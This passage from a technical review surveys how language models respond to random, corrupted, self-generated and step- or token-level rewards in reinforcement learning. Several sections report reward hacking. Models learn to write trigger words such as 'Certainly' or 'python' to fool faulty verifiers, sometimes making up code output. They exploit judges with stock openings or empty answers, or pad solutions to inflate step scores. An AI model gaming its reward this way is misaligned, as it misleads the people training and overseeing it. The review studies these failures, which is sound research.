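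Random steps can also change average behaviour. Suppose a model shows a habit in 10% of its answers, and an update is equally likely to double or halve the odds of that habit. The share becomes 18.2% or 5.3%, which averages 11.7%. But if the habit starts at 65%, as Qwen's use of code did, the average falls to 63.5%, so this effect can't explain why Qwen's use of code rose.

### How clipping could favour likely tokens

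Clipping can give random rewards a direction. Once earlier updates on the same batch have moved a token's probability ratio away from 1, the next update pushes it as follows (with $\varepsilon=0.2$):

| Current ratio | If the advantage is positive | If the advantage is negative | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.8 | up | none | up |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | up | down | none |
| above 1.2 | none | down | down |

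When a token's probability has moved too far from its old value, clipping on average pushes it back. But a token whose old probability was above 1/1.2, or about 0.83, can never reach 1.2 times that value, the upper limit of the clipping range, because that would be above 1. It can leave the range only by falling below it, where the average push is upwards. Over many updates, this would make predictable text even more predictable. Shao and colleagues propose that this clipping bias causes the gains.

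It is less clear why clipping would favour code over prose. If a single token with a probability of 0.65 decided between them, its probability ratio could go above 1.2, and clipping could either raise or lower its probability.

In the *Spurious Rewards* ablation, random rewards didn't reliably help without clipping, and the results varied between seeds. Mao and colleagues point out that a few of the runs without clipping still reached high scores.

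*Heuristics Considered Harmful* (Oertell, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) tested the bias without a language model. A program chose between two options that were equally good on average. GRPO drifted towards whichever option the program was more likely to choose at the start, while the plain policy gradient showed no such bias.

Oertell and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH with random rewards. RLOO and REBEL, two algorithms that follow the true policy gradient more closely, left accuracy flat. GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another. Oertell and colleagues attribute these changes to features of GRPO such as clipping and normalisation. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation*, by Chen and colleagues, they also blame flaws in evaluation. But opposite results from two seeds look more like a random walk than a steady bias. GRPO also takes larger steps here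 because it divides the advantages by the rewards' standard deviation of about 0.5, which roughly doubles them.

### Does clipping supply a learning signal?

Chen and colleagues repeated the random-reward training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B several times with and without clipping. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it, the opposite of what we would expect if clipping caused the gains. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens.

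They also derived a bound on the size of the clipping effect. With their settings, the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. That gap can narrow over many updates, because the unclipped part pushes in random directions and partly cancels itself out. Its total effect grows with the square root of the number of updates, while a steady bias grows in direct proportion, so a bias one seventeenth as large would catch up after $17^2$, or about 290, updates. The runs without clipping are therefore better evidence than the bound.

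Clipping did change entropy, making the model's outputs steadily less varied, whereas without clipping they could become more varied. Accuracy could rise in both cases, so lower entropy wasn't the cause of the gains either, although some methods deliberately train models to be more confident.

The two teams' results aren't strictly comparable. Chen and colleagues say that their prompt asks for a boxed answer and that Shao and colleagues' prompt doesn't. But Shao and colleagues report using Qwen's official prompt, which does ask for one. Oertell and colleagues also used a learning rate one fifth as high, a different training set and shorter rollouts.

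### Do stronger models lose less?

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards do less damage to a model that is already accurate. Suppose $n_c$ of the $G$ rollouts in a group are correct. Under true rewards, the correct rollouts score above the group's mean by a total of $n_c(1-n_c/G)$. Under random rewards, their average total is zero, so the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta]=\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}$$

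With 16 rollouts, the loss is 4 when eight are correct and 1.75 when either two or 14 are correct, so the formula doesn't by itself favour strong models over very weak ones. Chen and colleagues add that strong models lose more from correct answers that go unrewarded and less from wrong answers that are rewarded.

The formula explains why training is steadier for strong models better than it explains why their accuracy rises, because a smaller loss still isn't a gain and the average push towards correct answers is zero for every model.

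Their experiments do support a link between a model's strength and its gains from random rewards. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, went from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training with random rewards and no clipping. Around step 150, its updates became extremely large and its accuracy collapsed. It also improved with clipping, while the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained less. On harder questions from past AIME exams, the distilled Llama and QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model from the Qwen team, improved in the early passes through the questions, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fluctuated without much progress.

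### Could the model be recalling answers?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that the Qwen gains depend on contamination. To test this, they wrote a program called RandomCalculation that generates new arithmetic problems. True rewards produced lasting gains on these problems, but random rewards and rewards for wrong answers didn't.

One of Shao and colleagues' results also supports this. True rewards had a clear advantage on the AIME 2025 questions, which are newer than the training data of any model in the study. The other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

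The suspected contamination is in MATH-500, the test, so Chen and colleagues don't rule it out by objecting that their training questions don't appear in the published list of Qwen's training data. Their distilled Llama doesn't rule it out either, because they say that both its base model and its teacher show contamination on the same test. However, the weaker Qwen model gained less, which suggests that contamination alone isn't enough to produce the gains.

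In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked inside the network for signs that it was recalling answers. They gave the model incomplete questions, copied internal activity from one run into another, and altered individual neurons to see which changes affected the answer. They conclude that middle layers retrieve a memorised answer and later layers adapt to the retrieved signal.

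Yan and colleagues' choice of questions weakens this conclusion. They treat a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, but the model could also get it right because it now reasons better or finishes its answer. They found smaller gains on LiveMathBench, another mathematics test, and tentatively attribute those gains to formatting or to abilities the model wasn't using.

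### The same rollouts, two different learners

Mao and colleagues looked for gains on problems that a model can't have memorised. They generated 1,000 arithmetic word problems from templates and kept 200 for testing. Their main model was OLMo-2-7B, whose developers have released checkpoints (saved copies) from throughout its training.

They first prove that random rewards can't reveal the answers. Let $R_t$ be the reward at step $t$, $C_t$ whether the rollout is correct, $X_t$ the question and $H_t$ everything that happened earlier in training. Then

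$$I(R_t;C_t\mid H_t,X_t)=0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. They also show that changing the answer key wouldn't change the training at all. Suppose two runs use the same random draws but different answer keys. Since no update consults the key, both runs produce the same rollouts, rewards and parameters at every step.

The proof doesn't cover how researchers select among runs after training. Choosing the best of eight runs by test score can add up to $\log_2 8=3$ bits of information, and even one bit is enough to choose a very good run over a very bad one.

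The next experiment separated the model that generates the rollouts from the model that learns from them. Mao and colleagues took one checkpoint from the end of pre-training and another from 5 billion tokens into mid-training, and generated a set of rollouts with each. They then trained each checkpoint on each set, using identical random rewards, and ran each of the four combinations 16 times.

| Rollouts written by | Learner | Starting accuracy | Mean gain, in points | Best final accuracy |
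|---|---|---|---|---|
| pre-training checkpoint | pre-training checkpoint | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| pre-training checkpoint | mid-training checkpoint | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| mid-training checkpoint | pre-training checkpoint | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| mid-training checkpoint | mid-training checkpoint | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The mid-training checkpoint gained more from both sets of rollouts, so the difference can't come only from how many correct answers happened to earn a reward. The statistical evidence is weaker than the best scores suggest. Of six planned tests, only one remained significant after correction for multiple testing. It showed that the mid-training checkpoint changed more, in either direction, when both checkpoints learned from the pre-training checkpoint's rollouts.

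The scoring rule matters too. The pre-training checkpoint often answered a question and then invented another one, and the scoring program could take a number from the invented part as the answer. When Mao and colleagues ignored everything after a new question began, the pre-training checkpoint's starting accuracy was 41.5% instead of 2.5%, while the mid-training checkpoint started at 14.5%. Under this rule, the pre-training checkpoint did respond to training with random rewards, but its average fell to between 21% and 29%, while the mid-training checkpoint's average rose to between 38% and 39%.

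### Training on meaningless prompts

Mao and colleagues then replaced the training questions with random tokens. In one version they kept the surrounding template, an instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. In another, the whole prompt was random tokens. They trained a checkpoint from the end of mid-training, which had a starting accuracy of about 20.5%, and always tested it on real questions.

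| Training prompt | Mean final accuracy | Best run | Gained over 10 points | Ended at 5% or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| real questions | 14.0% | 78.0% | 3 of 32 | 15 of 32 |
| real questions with the words shuffled | 15.6% | 55.5% | 2 of 16 | 6 of 16 |
| questions on unrelated subjects | 23.3% | 86.5% | 2 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| random tokens, with the maths template | 17.5% | 68.5% | 4 of 32 | 8 of 32 |
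| random tokens only | 20.4% | 23.0% | 0 of 32 | 0 of 32 |

(The first three rows also used the maths template.)

The model didn't need a solvable problem to improve, but it apparently needed some indication of the task. With random tokens and the template, half of the runs changed by more than 10 points in one direction or the other, while none did without the template. Training without the template still changed the parameters, and by one measure the trained adapter weights ended up slightly larger than with it, but those changes had little effect on answers to maths questions.

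The average results differ greatly from the best runs. Training on random tokens with the template raised one run to 68.5% accuracy but lowered accuracy by about 3 points on average. Qwen2.5-7B also changed much more with the template. Its eight final scores ranged from 0% to 91.5% with it, compared with 43% to 51% without it.

### Three stages of training response

To find out when random rewards start to work, Mao and colleagues trained 37 OLMo-2 checkpoints for 500 steps on the arithmetic problems. They used four runs per checkpoint with true rewards and eight with random ones. Three of the checkpoints illustrate the stages they describe:

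| Checkpoint | Stage | Starting accuracy | Mean gain, true rewards | Mean gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 billion tokens | dormant | 0.5% | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| end of pre-training, 3,896 billion tokens | receptive | 2.5% | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| 5 billion tokens into mid-training | autodidactic (self-taught) | 13.5% | 85.9 | 26.8 |

A model's starting accuracy poorly predicts how much it will improve with reinforcement learning. The pretraining checkpoints at 462 and 839 billion tokens both scored 3.5% before reinforcement learning, but with true rewards their best runs reached 8.5% and 55.0%.

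The 26.8-point gain is an average over eight runs with very different outcomes. Four ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, and the other four between 2.5% and 17.5%. That gain is also the largest mean gain from random rewards at any of the 12 mid-training checkpoints. The lowest was −11.8 points, only three exceeded 10 points, and the average over all 12 was 3.7. With true rewards, the average gain at the same checkpoints was 76 points.

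Charts of the best run hide most of this variation. The best of eight runs ended above 50% at seven of the 12 mid-training checkpoints, but only 15 of all 96 runs did. Accuracy reached 50% on at least one scheduled test in 35 runs, but had fallen back by the end in 20 of them. In a separate experiment, five runs trained on true rewards for 50 steps and then switched to random ones. One of these scored 90.5% at step 100 and 3.0% at the end.

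The stages came in a similar order for other tasks and models, but their timing varied. On questions about invented people and cities, true rewards raised accuracy to about 97% at 462 billion tokens, long before they worked well for arithmetic. OLMo-3-7B responded strongly to random rewards only late in mid-training, with a mean gain of about 18 points, and the smaller SmolLM2-1.7B never responded strongly to them.

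### Which explanations fit the results?

Clipping isn't necessary for gains from random rewards. The updates in the shared-rollout experiment didn't use it, and one run still reached 80%. In an earlier set of Mao and colleagues' runs, clipping was switched on but never took effect, and five of 15 random-reward runs with groups of four gained more than 10 points. Clipping may still contribute when a trainer makes several updates from each batch, because the bias in Oertell and colleagues' two-option problem is real.

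Recalling stored answers can't explain gains on newly generated problems, but OLMo-2 may well have known the procedure, since its mid-training data included similar word problems. Contamination remains a plausible explanation for part of Qwen's gain on MATH-500. Wu and colleagues' negative result on new arithmetic doesn't rule out occasional successes. If 15 in 96 runs end above 50%, as in OLMo-2's mid-training, three runs would all finish at or below 50% about 60% of the time.

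The accuracy of a model's own rollouts may matter, as Chen and colleagues propose, but it can't explain why two learners respond differently to the same rollouts. Mao and colleagues attribute the difference to abilities that a model has but doesn't reliably use. This explanation fits their results but doesn't identify what changes during training, and they acknowledge that the model may simply have found a better way of producing answers.

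Some of the improvement may come from stopping after the answer. When Mao and colleagues scored only the first block of text from OLMo-3 at the end of pre-training, its accuracy rose from 15.5% to 53% without further training. Learning the required answer format doesn't explain the improvement, because all 15 OLMo-2 runs that ended above 50% fell below it under a rule that required the requested answer line, and 11 scored zero. Stopping sooner also can't fully explain the gains of the mid-training checkpoint in the shared-rollout experiment, which improved even when the scoring program ignored invented questions.

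I think a random walk explains the OLMo-2 results best. Training just 13 parameters can noticeably raise a model's accuracy, so a small change in the weights may be enough to make some models much better. Random updates would find such a change in some runs, miss it in others, and often undo it later. For models without the relevant skills, no small change would be enough. This would explain why results vary widely between runs and why gains disappear, but it fits less well with a model that improves steadily in run after run.

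## What happens when rewards are wrong, self-generated or more detailed?

Most real answer checkers fall between perfect and random. Researchers have tested such cases by corrupting the rewards, letting the model grade its own work, and giving it more than one reward per rollout.

### Randomly reversed marks

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO on 57,000 mathematics problems. For a random share of the questions, they reversed the rewards for all four rollouts, giving wrong answers 1 and correct answers 0. The model's score on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.85% with accurate rewards, and to 72.02% with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions. At 50%, where the rewards carry no information about correctness, training collapsed.

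Under GRPO, reversing every mark in a group reverses every advantage. If this happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat A']=(1-2p)\,\hat A$$

At 40%, only a fifth of the original push remains, but it still points the right way.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) derive this formula in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* and report a similar pattern for programming. They trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short Python problems with three tests each, using the share of tests passed as the reward. With accurate rewards, the model averaged 0.890 on held-out problems late in training. Reversing the rewards in up to 20% of groups lowered this score by less than 0.01, and reversing 30% lowered it by 0.02, but reversing 40% or more lowered it substantially. Each setting had only three to six runs, and the results varied enough that the true effect of 20% reversal on the 90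 held-out problems could plausibly be anything from a loss of 0.029 to a gain of 0.018.

It also matters which marks go wrong together. The table gives the best held-out score when the researchers reversed 10% of the marks in different patterns:

| What they reversed | Best score |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0.900 |
| all results for a whole group | 0.891 |
| one test's results for a whole group | 0.893 |
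| all results for a single program | 0.864 |
| single test results | 0.854 |

Lv and colleagues did not test errors in individual rollouts because they expected these only to slow training. The table suggests that such errors do more harm than reversing whole groups, although most of these settings had only one or two runs. A likely reason is that GRPO ignores groups whose marks are all equal. When all eight programs in a group are correct, reversing the whole group leaves the marks equal, but reversing one mark gives that correct program an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven +0.38. With 10% errors, more than half of these all-correct groups contain at least one reversed mark.

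Tolerance for errors also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi note that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in Lv and colleagues' experiments when rewards were reversed for only 30% of questions, even though $J$ was still 0.4.

Rad and colleagues argue that random errors affect how fast a model learns but not where it ends up, as long as $J$ is positive. The delay can be long, though. Let $w$ be the share of wrong answers late in training, $t$ the training time and $\eta$ the step size. In their model of GRPO,

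$$w\approx\frac{4}{\eta^2t^2}\ \text{ with perfect marks},\qquad w\approx\frac{\sqrt{f_-(1-f_-)}}{\eta J t}\ \text{ if the verifier rejects some correct answers}$$

Reducing the remaining errors by a factor of 100 therefore takes 10 times as long with perfect marks and 100 times as long with false rejections. With a fixed budget, a run with false rejections may stop well before it catches up with one that has perfect marks. In the Python experiments, Qwen2.5-3B ended at 20.8% with clean marks. At $J=0.3$, it ended at 16.0% when most marking errors were false rejections and 14.6% when most were false acceptances.

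### Wrong answer keys

A mistake in the answer key does more damage than randomly reversing rewards because it rewards the same wrong answer every time the question comes up. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined the data behind a surprising result in *Spurious Rewards*, where rewarding wrong answers raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 24.1 points. They found that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were correct. Some questions had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking program missed an equivalent form.

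They removed these and retrained the model on 12,769 questions whose answer keys were all wrong. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than the model trained on correct keys, and no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in a box. The model apparently learned little from the wrong keys beyond the answer format.

Scores fell by an average of 1.5 points when 10% of the answer keys were wrong and 9.8 points when all of them were, and no error rate was clearly safe. With half the keys wrong, five modified algorithms, including DAPO and Dr. GRPO, still scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO with correct keys.

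The wrong keys came from the model's own mistakes, which makes them especially easy to learn. The model received an average reward 149% higher than with correct keys, and its answers to AIME questions shrank from 1,343 tokens to 932. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers as keys instead, the model ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting score. Almost no answers match a random key, and GRPO gives the rare accidental match a large advantage.

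Errors like these are common in real datasets. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a collection of questions paired with database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher after training on the corrected examples than after training on the originals.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, introduced specific faults into verifiers and observed what models learned. They trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756.

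| Fault in the verifier | Result |
|---|---|
| rejects some correct answers at random | slower learning, mostly with a similar final score |
| rejects correct answers that use a certain formatting mark | the model drops the mark, then learns normally |
| accepts answers close to the correct one | accuracy levels off early |
| accepts anything containing "Certainly" | accuracy levels off at 64.3% |
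| accepts anything containing "python" | accuracy falls to 0.6% |

Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy reached 85.6% with a clean verifier. Rewarding the trigger words "Certainly!" and "python" had different effects because of the text that came with each word. A model can write "Certainly!" and still do the sum correctly, but once every rollout contains the word, they all earn the reward and the model has nothing more to learn from. Rewarding "python" led the model to write code it couldn't run and make up the output, so training replaced working arithmetic with invented numbers.

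Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by how often a trigger appears at the start and how much extra reward it brings. Models didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. For instance, if made-up code output is almost always wrong, accepting it half the time gives an average reward of 0.5, which is less than a model earns if it already gets 60% of the sums right.

The verifier's initial error rate is therefore a poor predictor of whether training will collapse. Training sometimes collapsed even when the verifier accepted very few wrong answers at the start. It collapsed with one verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer, but accuracy merely leveled off when near misses on both sides were accepted, even though the error rate was strictly higher.

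Gupta and Joshi describe similar failures with ordinary verifiers. One language-model judge tended to approve stock openings, and after training, 94.26% of the model's outputs were just "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly because the model learned to submit empty answers. By contrast, incomplete programming tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points in one experiment but changed held-out accuracy by only 0.20, since the model didn't learn to exploit the gaps in the tests.

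A reward that doesn't check correctness can be useful for a while. Lv and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for using any of 40 phrases such as "First I need to", regardless of its final answer. Its MATH-500 score peaked at 70.21%, close to the 75.85% it reached with answer checking. Later in training, the model kept revisiting its reasoning until it hit the length limit, sometimes after it had found the correct answer, and its score fell. A penalty for repetition didn't prevent this, because the model tried a different approach to the same problem each time.

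### Majority votes and confidence

Several methods from 2025 do not use an answer key. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) has the model answer each test question many times, treats the most common answer as correct, and rewards the rollouts that agree with it. Gupta and Joshi report that TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2%.

At the start of TTRL training, only 37% of the majority answers were correct, but 92% of the marks were, because most wrong answers didn't match the majority and so correctly received no reward. Mostly correct marks can still push the model towards wrong answers. Suppose that out of 16 answers, three give the same wrong number, two are correct, and the other 11 are all different and wrong. The vote rewards the three, so 11 of the 16 marks are correct. But neither correct answer gets a reward and three of the 14 wrong ones do, so $J$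 is −0.21. The vote pushes the model towards correct answers only on questions where the majority answer is correct.

Other methods reward the model's confidence. Intuitor scores a rollout by its self-certainty, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from an even spread over the vocabulary. Entropy minimisation, proposed by Agarwal and others, trains the model to make its own text less varied. A model that gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% can reduce the variety by settling on either, so the method works only when the model's preferred answers are mostly correct.

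*Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that TTRL can raise accuracy above the share of questions where the initial majority is correct. At the start, the majority of 16 answers from Qwen2.5-7B was correct on 54.2% of MATH-500 questions. After 30 training steps, the accuracy of single answers had risen from 40.8% to 62.1%, and the majority was correct on 70.5% of questions. Single answers could not have passed 54.2% if each vote affected only its own question, so something the model learned on some questions must have helped on others. Part of what it learned was probably the answer format, because a separate run that rewarded only the format gained 14.5 points on the same test.

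### Longer runs

These gains often don't last. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, every reward based on the model's own outputs eventually led to collapse on large training sets, within about 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. In one majority-vote run, the share of correct marks fell from about 80% to 48% in 260 steps while the model's reward kept rising. In another study, rollout accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% as the reward rose.

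The example with 16 answers shows how this can happen. As the vote reinforces the wrong number, more rollouts repeat it. Eventually, 14 of the 16 might give that number, while one gives the correct answer and one gives a different wrong answer. Only one of the 16 marks would then be right, but the average reward would be close to the maximum because almost all the answers match the majority.

Intuitor remained stable for 150 steps when the current model calculated the confidence scores (self-certainty). When a fixed copy of the starting model calculated them, the model being trained learned to exploit them by about step 100. But training with self-certainty also collapsed in other researchers' longer runs, so updating the scorer seems only to delay the problem.

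A model can lose the ability to solve some problems without its average accuracy falling. Across three models trained by majority vote, 21.6% of problems went from solvable to unsolved and only 0.7% went the other way, yet the accuracy of single answers stayed level or rose. The models became more reliable on problems they already solved fairly often, but stopped finding rare correct answers to the rest.

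A small amount of outside checking can help a lot. In one study, supplying correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they picked them at random. Another method rewarded a majority answer only when the proof checker Lean confirmed it. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 across nine tests, compared with 35.56 when trained on true rewards.

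### Reinforcing everything, or only penalising failures

Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, first trained models without a reward by giving every rollout an advantage of 1, then trained them with ordinary rewards. They compare this to classic experiments in which rats explored a maze without food and then learned quickly once food appeared.

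| Model (all instruction-tuned) | Average before training | After the unrewarded phase | Rewards only | Unrewarded phase, then rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.8 | 12.1 | 22.2 | 23.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.8 | 25.8 | 39.1 | 39.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.5 | 30.9 | 32.4 | 35.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1 | 42.8 | 43.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.0 | 52.0 | 54.8 | 55.6 |

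The large gains in the unrewarded phase depend on very low starting scores. The 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 18.6% on MATH-500 before training and 26.8% after the unrewarded phase, but Wu and colleagues measured 32.5% for the same model without any training. The model may have mainly learned to answer in the format the test expected.

The two-phase method beats rewards alone by only 0.4 to 3.1 points, and each figure comes from the checkpoint with the best average. More than half of the 3.1-point gain, which is for the smallest Qwen model, comes from solving three more problems on AIME 2024.

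Xiong and colleagues also offer a proof that the unrewarded phase improves performance. The proof assumes that wherever the model has moved away from its reference version, it has moved towards better tokens, which is much of what the proof is meant to show. At the start of training the two versions are identical, so the formula predicts no change. Without clipping or a KL penalty, the average gradient from a constant advantage is also zero, as it is with random rewards, so the gains from the unrewarded phase could have similar causes to those from random rewards.

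Another approach uses accurate rewards but has the model learn only from its wrong answers. The trainer ignores the correct rollouts and makes the wrong ones less likely, which leaves more probability for everything else. In 2025, Zhu and others reported that a model could learn about as well this way as from ordinary reinforcement learning. This also keeps the model's answers more varied.

Suppressing wrong answers should work better when the model gives only a few different ones. If it gives the correct answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer the rest of the time, suppressing that wrong answer leaves only the correct one. If it spreads its guesses evenly over 100 answers, ruling out 50 wrong ones raises the probability of the correct answer only from 1% to 2%.

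### Do these results hold on unfamiliar tasks?

Most of these surprising results come from Qwen models and mathematics. *Mirage or Method?* tests whether they hold more widely. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DAPO on mathematics problems and on logic puzzles from the SynLogic collection. Both models almost always failed the puzzles before training.

| What the model learned from | Qwen, MATH-500 | Qwen, SynLogic | Llama, MATH-500 | Llama, SynLogic |
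|---|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 40.8 | 1.5 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| true rewards | 71.0 | 42.6 | 38.6 | 21.0 |
| random rewards | 57.5 | 10.2 | 26.8 | 0.0 |
| rewards for wrong answers | 57.0 | 0.0 | 26.4 | 0.8 |
| majority vote | 69.4 | 2.8 | 37.7 | 1.5 |
| entropy minimisation | 70.8 | 1.5 | 38.3 | 0.8 |
| failures only | 68.7 | 1.5 | 36.9 | 0.0 |
| successes only | 70.3 | 24.8 | 35.7 | 13.0 |
| one selected question | 65.2 | 0.8 | 30.3 | 0.8 |

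Qwen improved almost as much on mathematics when trained with majority votes, entropy minimisation or failures alone as it did with true rewards. On the puzzles, those three methods barely helped, while true rewards raised its accuracy from 1.5% to 42.6%. Training on successes alone produced more than half of that gain. When a model hardly ever finds the answer, it learns much more from a success than from another failure.

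The training set was an easier version of SynLogic, which probably helped true rewards work from such a low starting point. Early batches often contained very few groups with differing rewards, so the researchers duplicated these usable groups to fill each batch.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the surprising results depend on "model-task alignment", meaning how well the starting model already does on a task, measured by pass@k. They argue that contamination is not the cause, because both models also improved with random rewards on a set of puzzles that redefine arithmetic operations. Neither model could complete these puzzle questions from memory when given part of the text, whereas Qwen reproduced the rest of a MATH-500 question exactly 21.2% of the time when given 60% of it.

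The link to starting ability is looser than this summary suggests. Llama counts as weak at mathematics here, yet majority voting and entropy minimisation produced most of the six-point gain that true rewards did. Qwen began with a higher score on BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks, than on MATH-500, but random rewards lowered its BBH score from 45.2% to 32.7%. Random rewards also raised its SynLogic score to 10.2%, which the theory doesn't predict. Still, only training that used true marks for successes produced big gains on the puzzles for both models.

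### Marks for each step

A process reward model is a second network that scores every step of a solution, usually by estimating how likely the solution is to reach a correct answer from that step. It is meant to avoid penalising the correct steps in a failed solution.

DeepSeek tried scoring individual reasoning steps for R1 and gave it up. In its January 2025 paper, DeepSeek explained that it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels were poor and human labelling doesn't scale. Reward hacking also meant retraining the scoring network, which took extra resources.

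If trainers add up the scores for each step, a model can raise its total by padding the solution. Ten steps that each score 0.8 total 8, and adding ten restatements of the problem that each score 0.9 raises the total to 17. *Stop Summation* (2025) proposes judging a solution by its weakest step instead. The weakest step still scores 0.8 after the restatements are added, so the padding doesn't raise the solution's score.

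This doesn't solve everything, because a short reply with no solution in it may have no weak step. *Stop Summation* found that scoring networks gave meaningless steps high scores, because the score for each step didn't reflect that nothing useful would follow. Also rewarding correct final answers helped, but a Qwen2.5-7B run that combined both rewards, with step scores weighted double, still collapsed at training step 365.

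Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which replacing the answer check with a step-scoring network reduced a small model's accuracy on GSM8K from 71.11% to 31.16%. Using the network only when every rollout in a group had failed kept the model from exploiting it in this way. GRPO otherwise learns nothing from those groups.

*Cliff* (2026) uses a judge to find the first mistake in a failed rollout and treats the valid reasoning before it more leniently. If tokens in this valid opening earned half as much as tokens in a correct solution, a long failed rollout could earn more in total than a correct one, because correct rollouts were only about 30% of the maximum length. *Cliff* therefore requires this fraction to be below 0.3 and sets it to zero in its main experiments, so a valid opening avoids most of the penalty but earns no reward.

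Where software can check the steps exactly, the scores are much harder to exploit. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriLogic*, have a model argue separately that a statement is true, that it is false, and that the premises don't settle the matter. Lean checks the proofs in the first two arguments. Each token gets an advantage for the final answer plus a separate one for the argument it belongs to:

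$$A_{i,t}=A_i^{\text{answer}}+\lambda A_{i,r(t)}^{\text{argument}}$$

where $r(t)$ is the argument containing token $t$ of rollout $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second part. If the final answer is correct but one proof is invalid, the tokens in that argument can be penalised while the rest are reinforced. Averaged over six logic tests, the system beat the strongest alternative by 1.83% with Qwen3-8B, 6.39% with Qwen3-4B and 5.00% with Llama-3.1-8B. The full system can also repair a failed proof up to three times at test time, so the training reward isn't responsible for all of this.

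A reward can also become more informative without judging individual steps. Some methods let the model finish its reasoning, then use the probability it gives to the reference answer as the reward. When there is only one correct answer, this equals the average mark the model would get if it answered many times from the same reasoning. On a hard question, all 16 rollouts may end in wrong answers, but one chain of thought may have given the correct answer a 3% probability and another 0.2%, and GRPO can learn from that difference. Gupta and Joshi point out that such rewards still give too little credit to correct answers worded differently from the reference.

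### Scores for each token

On-policy distillation gives a score for every token. The student model writes its own rollout, and a stronger teacher model calculates how likely it would have been to choose each of the same tokens. The reward for token $o_t$ is

$$r_t=\log\pi_T(o_t\mid h_t)-\log\pi_\theta(o_t\mid h_t)$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher, $\pi_\theta$ the student, and $h_t$ the question and everything written so far. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.05, the reward is −2.3. If the student gave it 0.2 and the teacher 0.8, the reward is +1.4.

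Fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions shows the student only text the teacher would write. Here the student also gets feedback after its own mistakes, in situations the teacher might never reach. Averaged over the student's possible choices, the reward at each token is at most zero, and is zero only when student and teacher agree. Padding an answer therefore doesn't raise its expected reward, whereas it can when a trainer adds up positive scores for steps.

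*Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, by Gernitis, cites a Thinking Machines Lab report that this was 50–100 times faster than reinforcement learning on final answers. The comparison assumes a teacher that can already do the task. If the teacher learned it through reinforcement learning, that slower training still had to happen first. The student also learns to imitate the teacher even when the teacher is wrong.

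In a student project at Stanford, Gernitis trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with rewards for final answers, steps and tokens. Only the step-level reward led to collapse. The runs lasted 100 updates of 16 rollouts, and the project treated every line break as a new step and added up the scores, so the result may reflect those choices more than step-level rewards in general.

Some 2026 methods get a score for each token without a stronger teacher by using written feedback, such as an error message from a program that crashed. In self-distillation policy optimisation, proposed by Hübotter and others, the same model serves as both student and teacher, but only the teacher sees the feedback $f$. In its simplest form, the signal for each token is

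$$\log\pi_\theta(o_t\mid h_t,f)-\log\pi_\theta(o_t\mid h_t)$$

Suppose a program crashed because a loop ran one step too far. Given the error message, the model might lower the probability of the faulty comparison sign from 0.6 to 0.06, which gives that token a score of −2.3. The probabilities of the other tokens would hardly change, so their scores would be near zero. A pass-or-fail mark would have penalised every token equally. But the method can locate a mistake only if the model can infer the cause of the error from the message.

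## Does this training add abilities that the starting model lacked?

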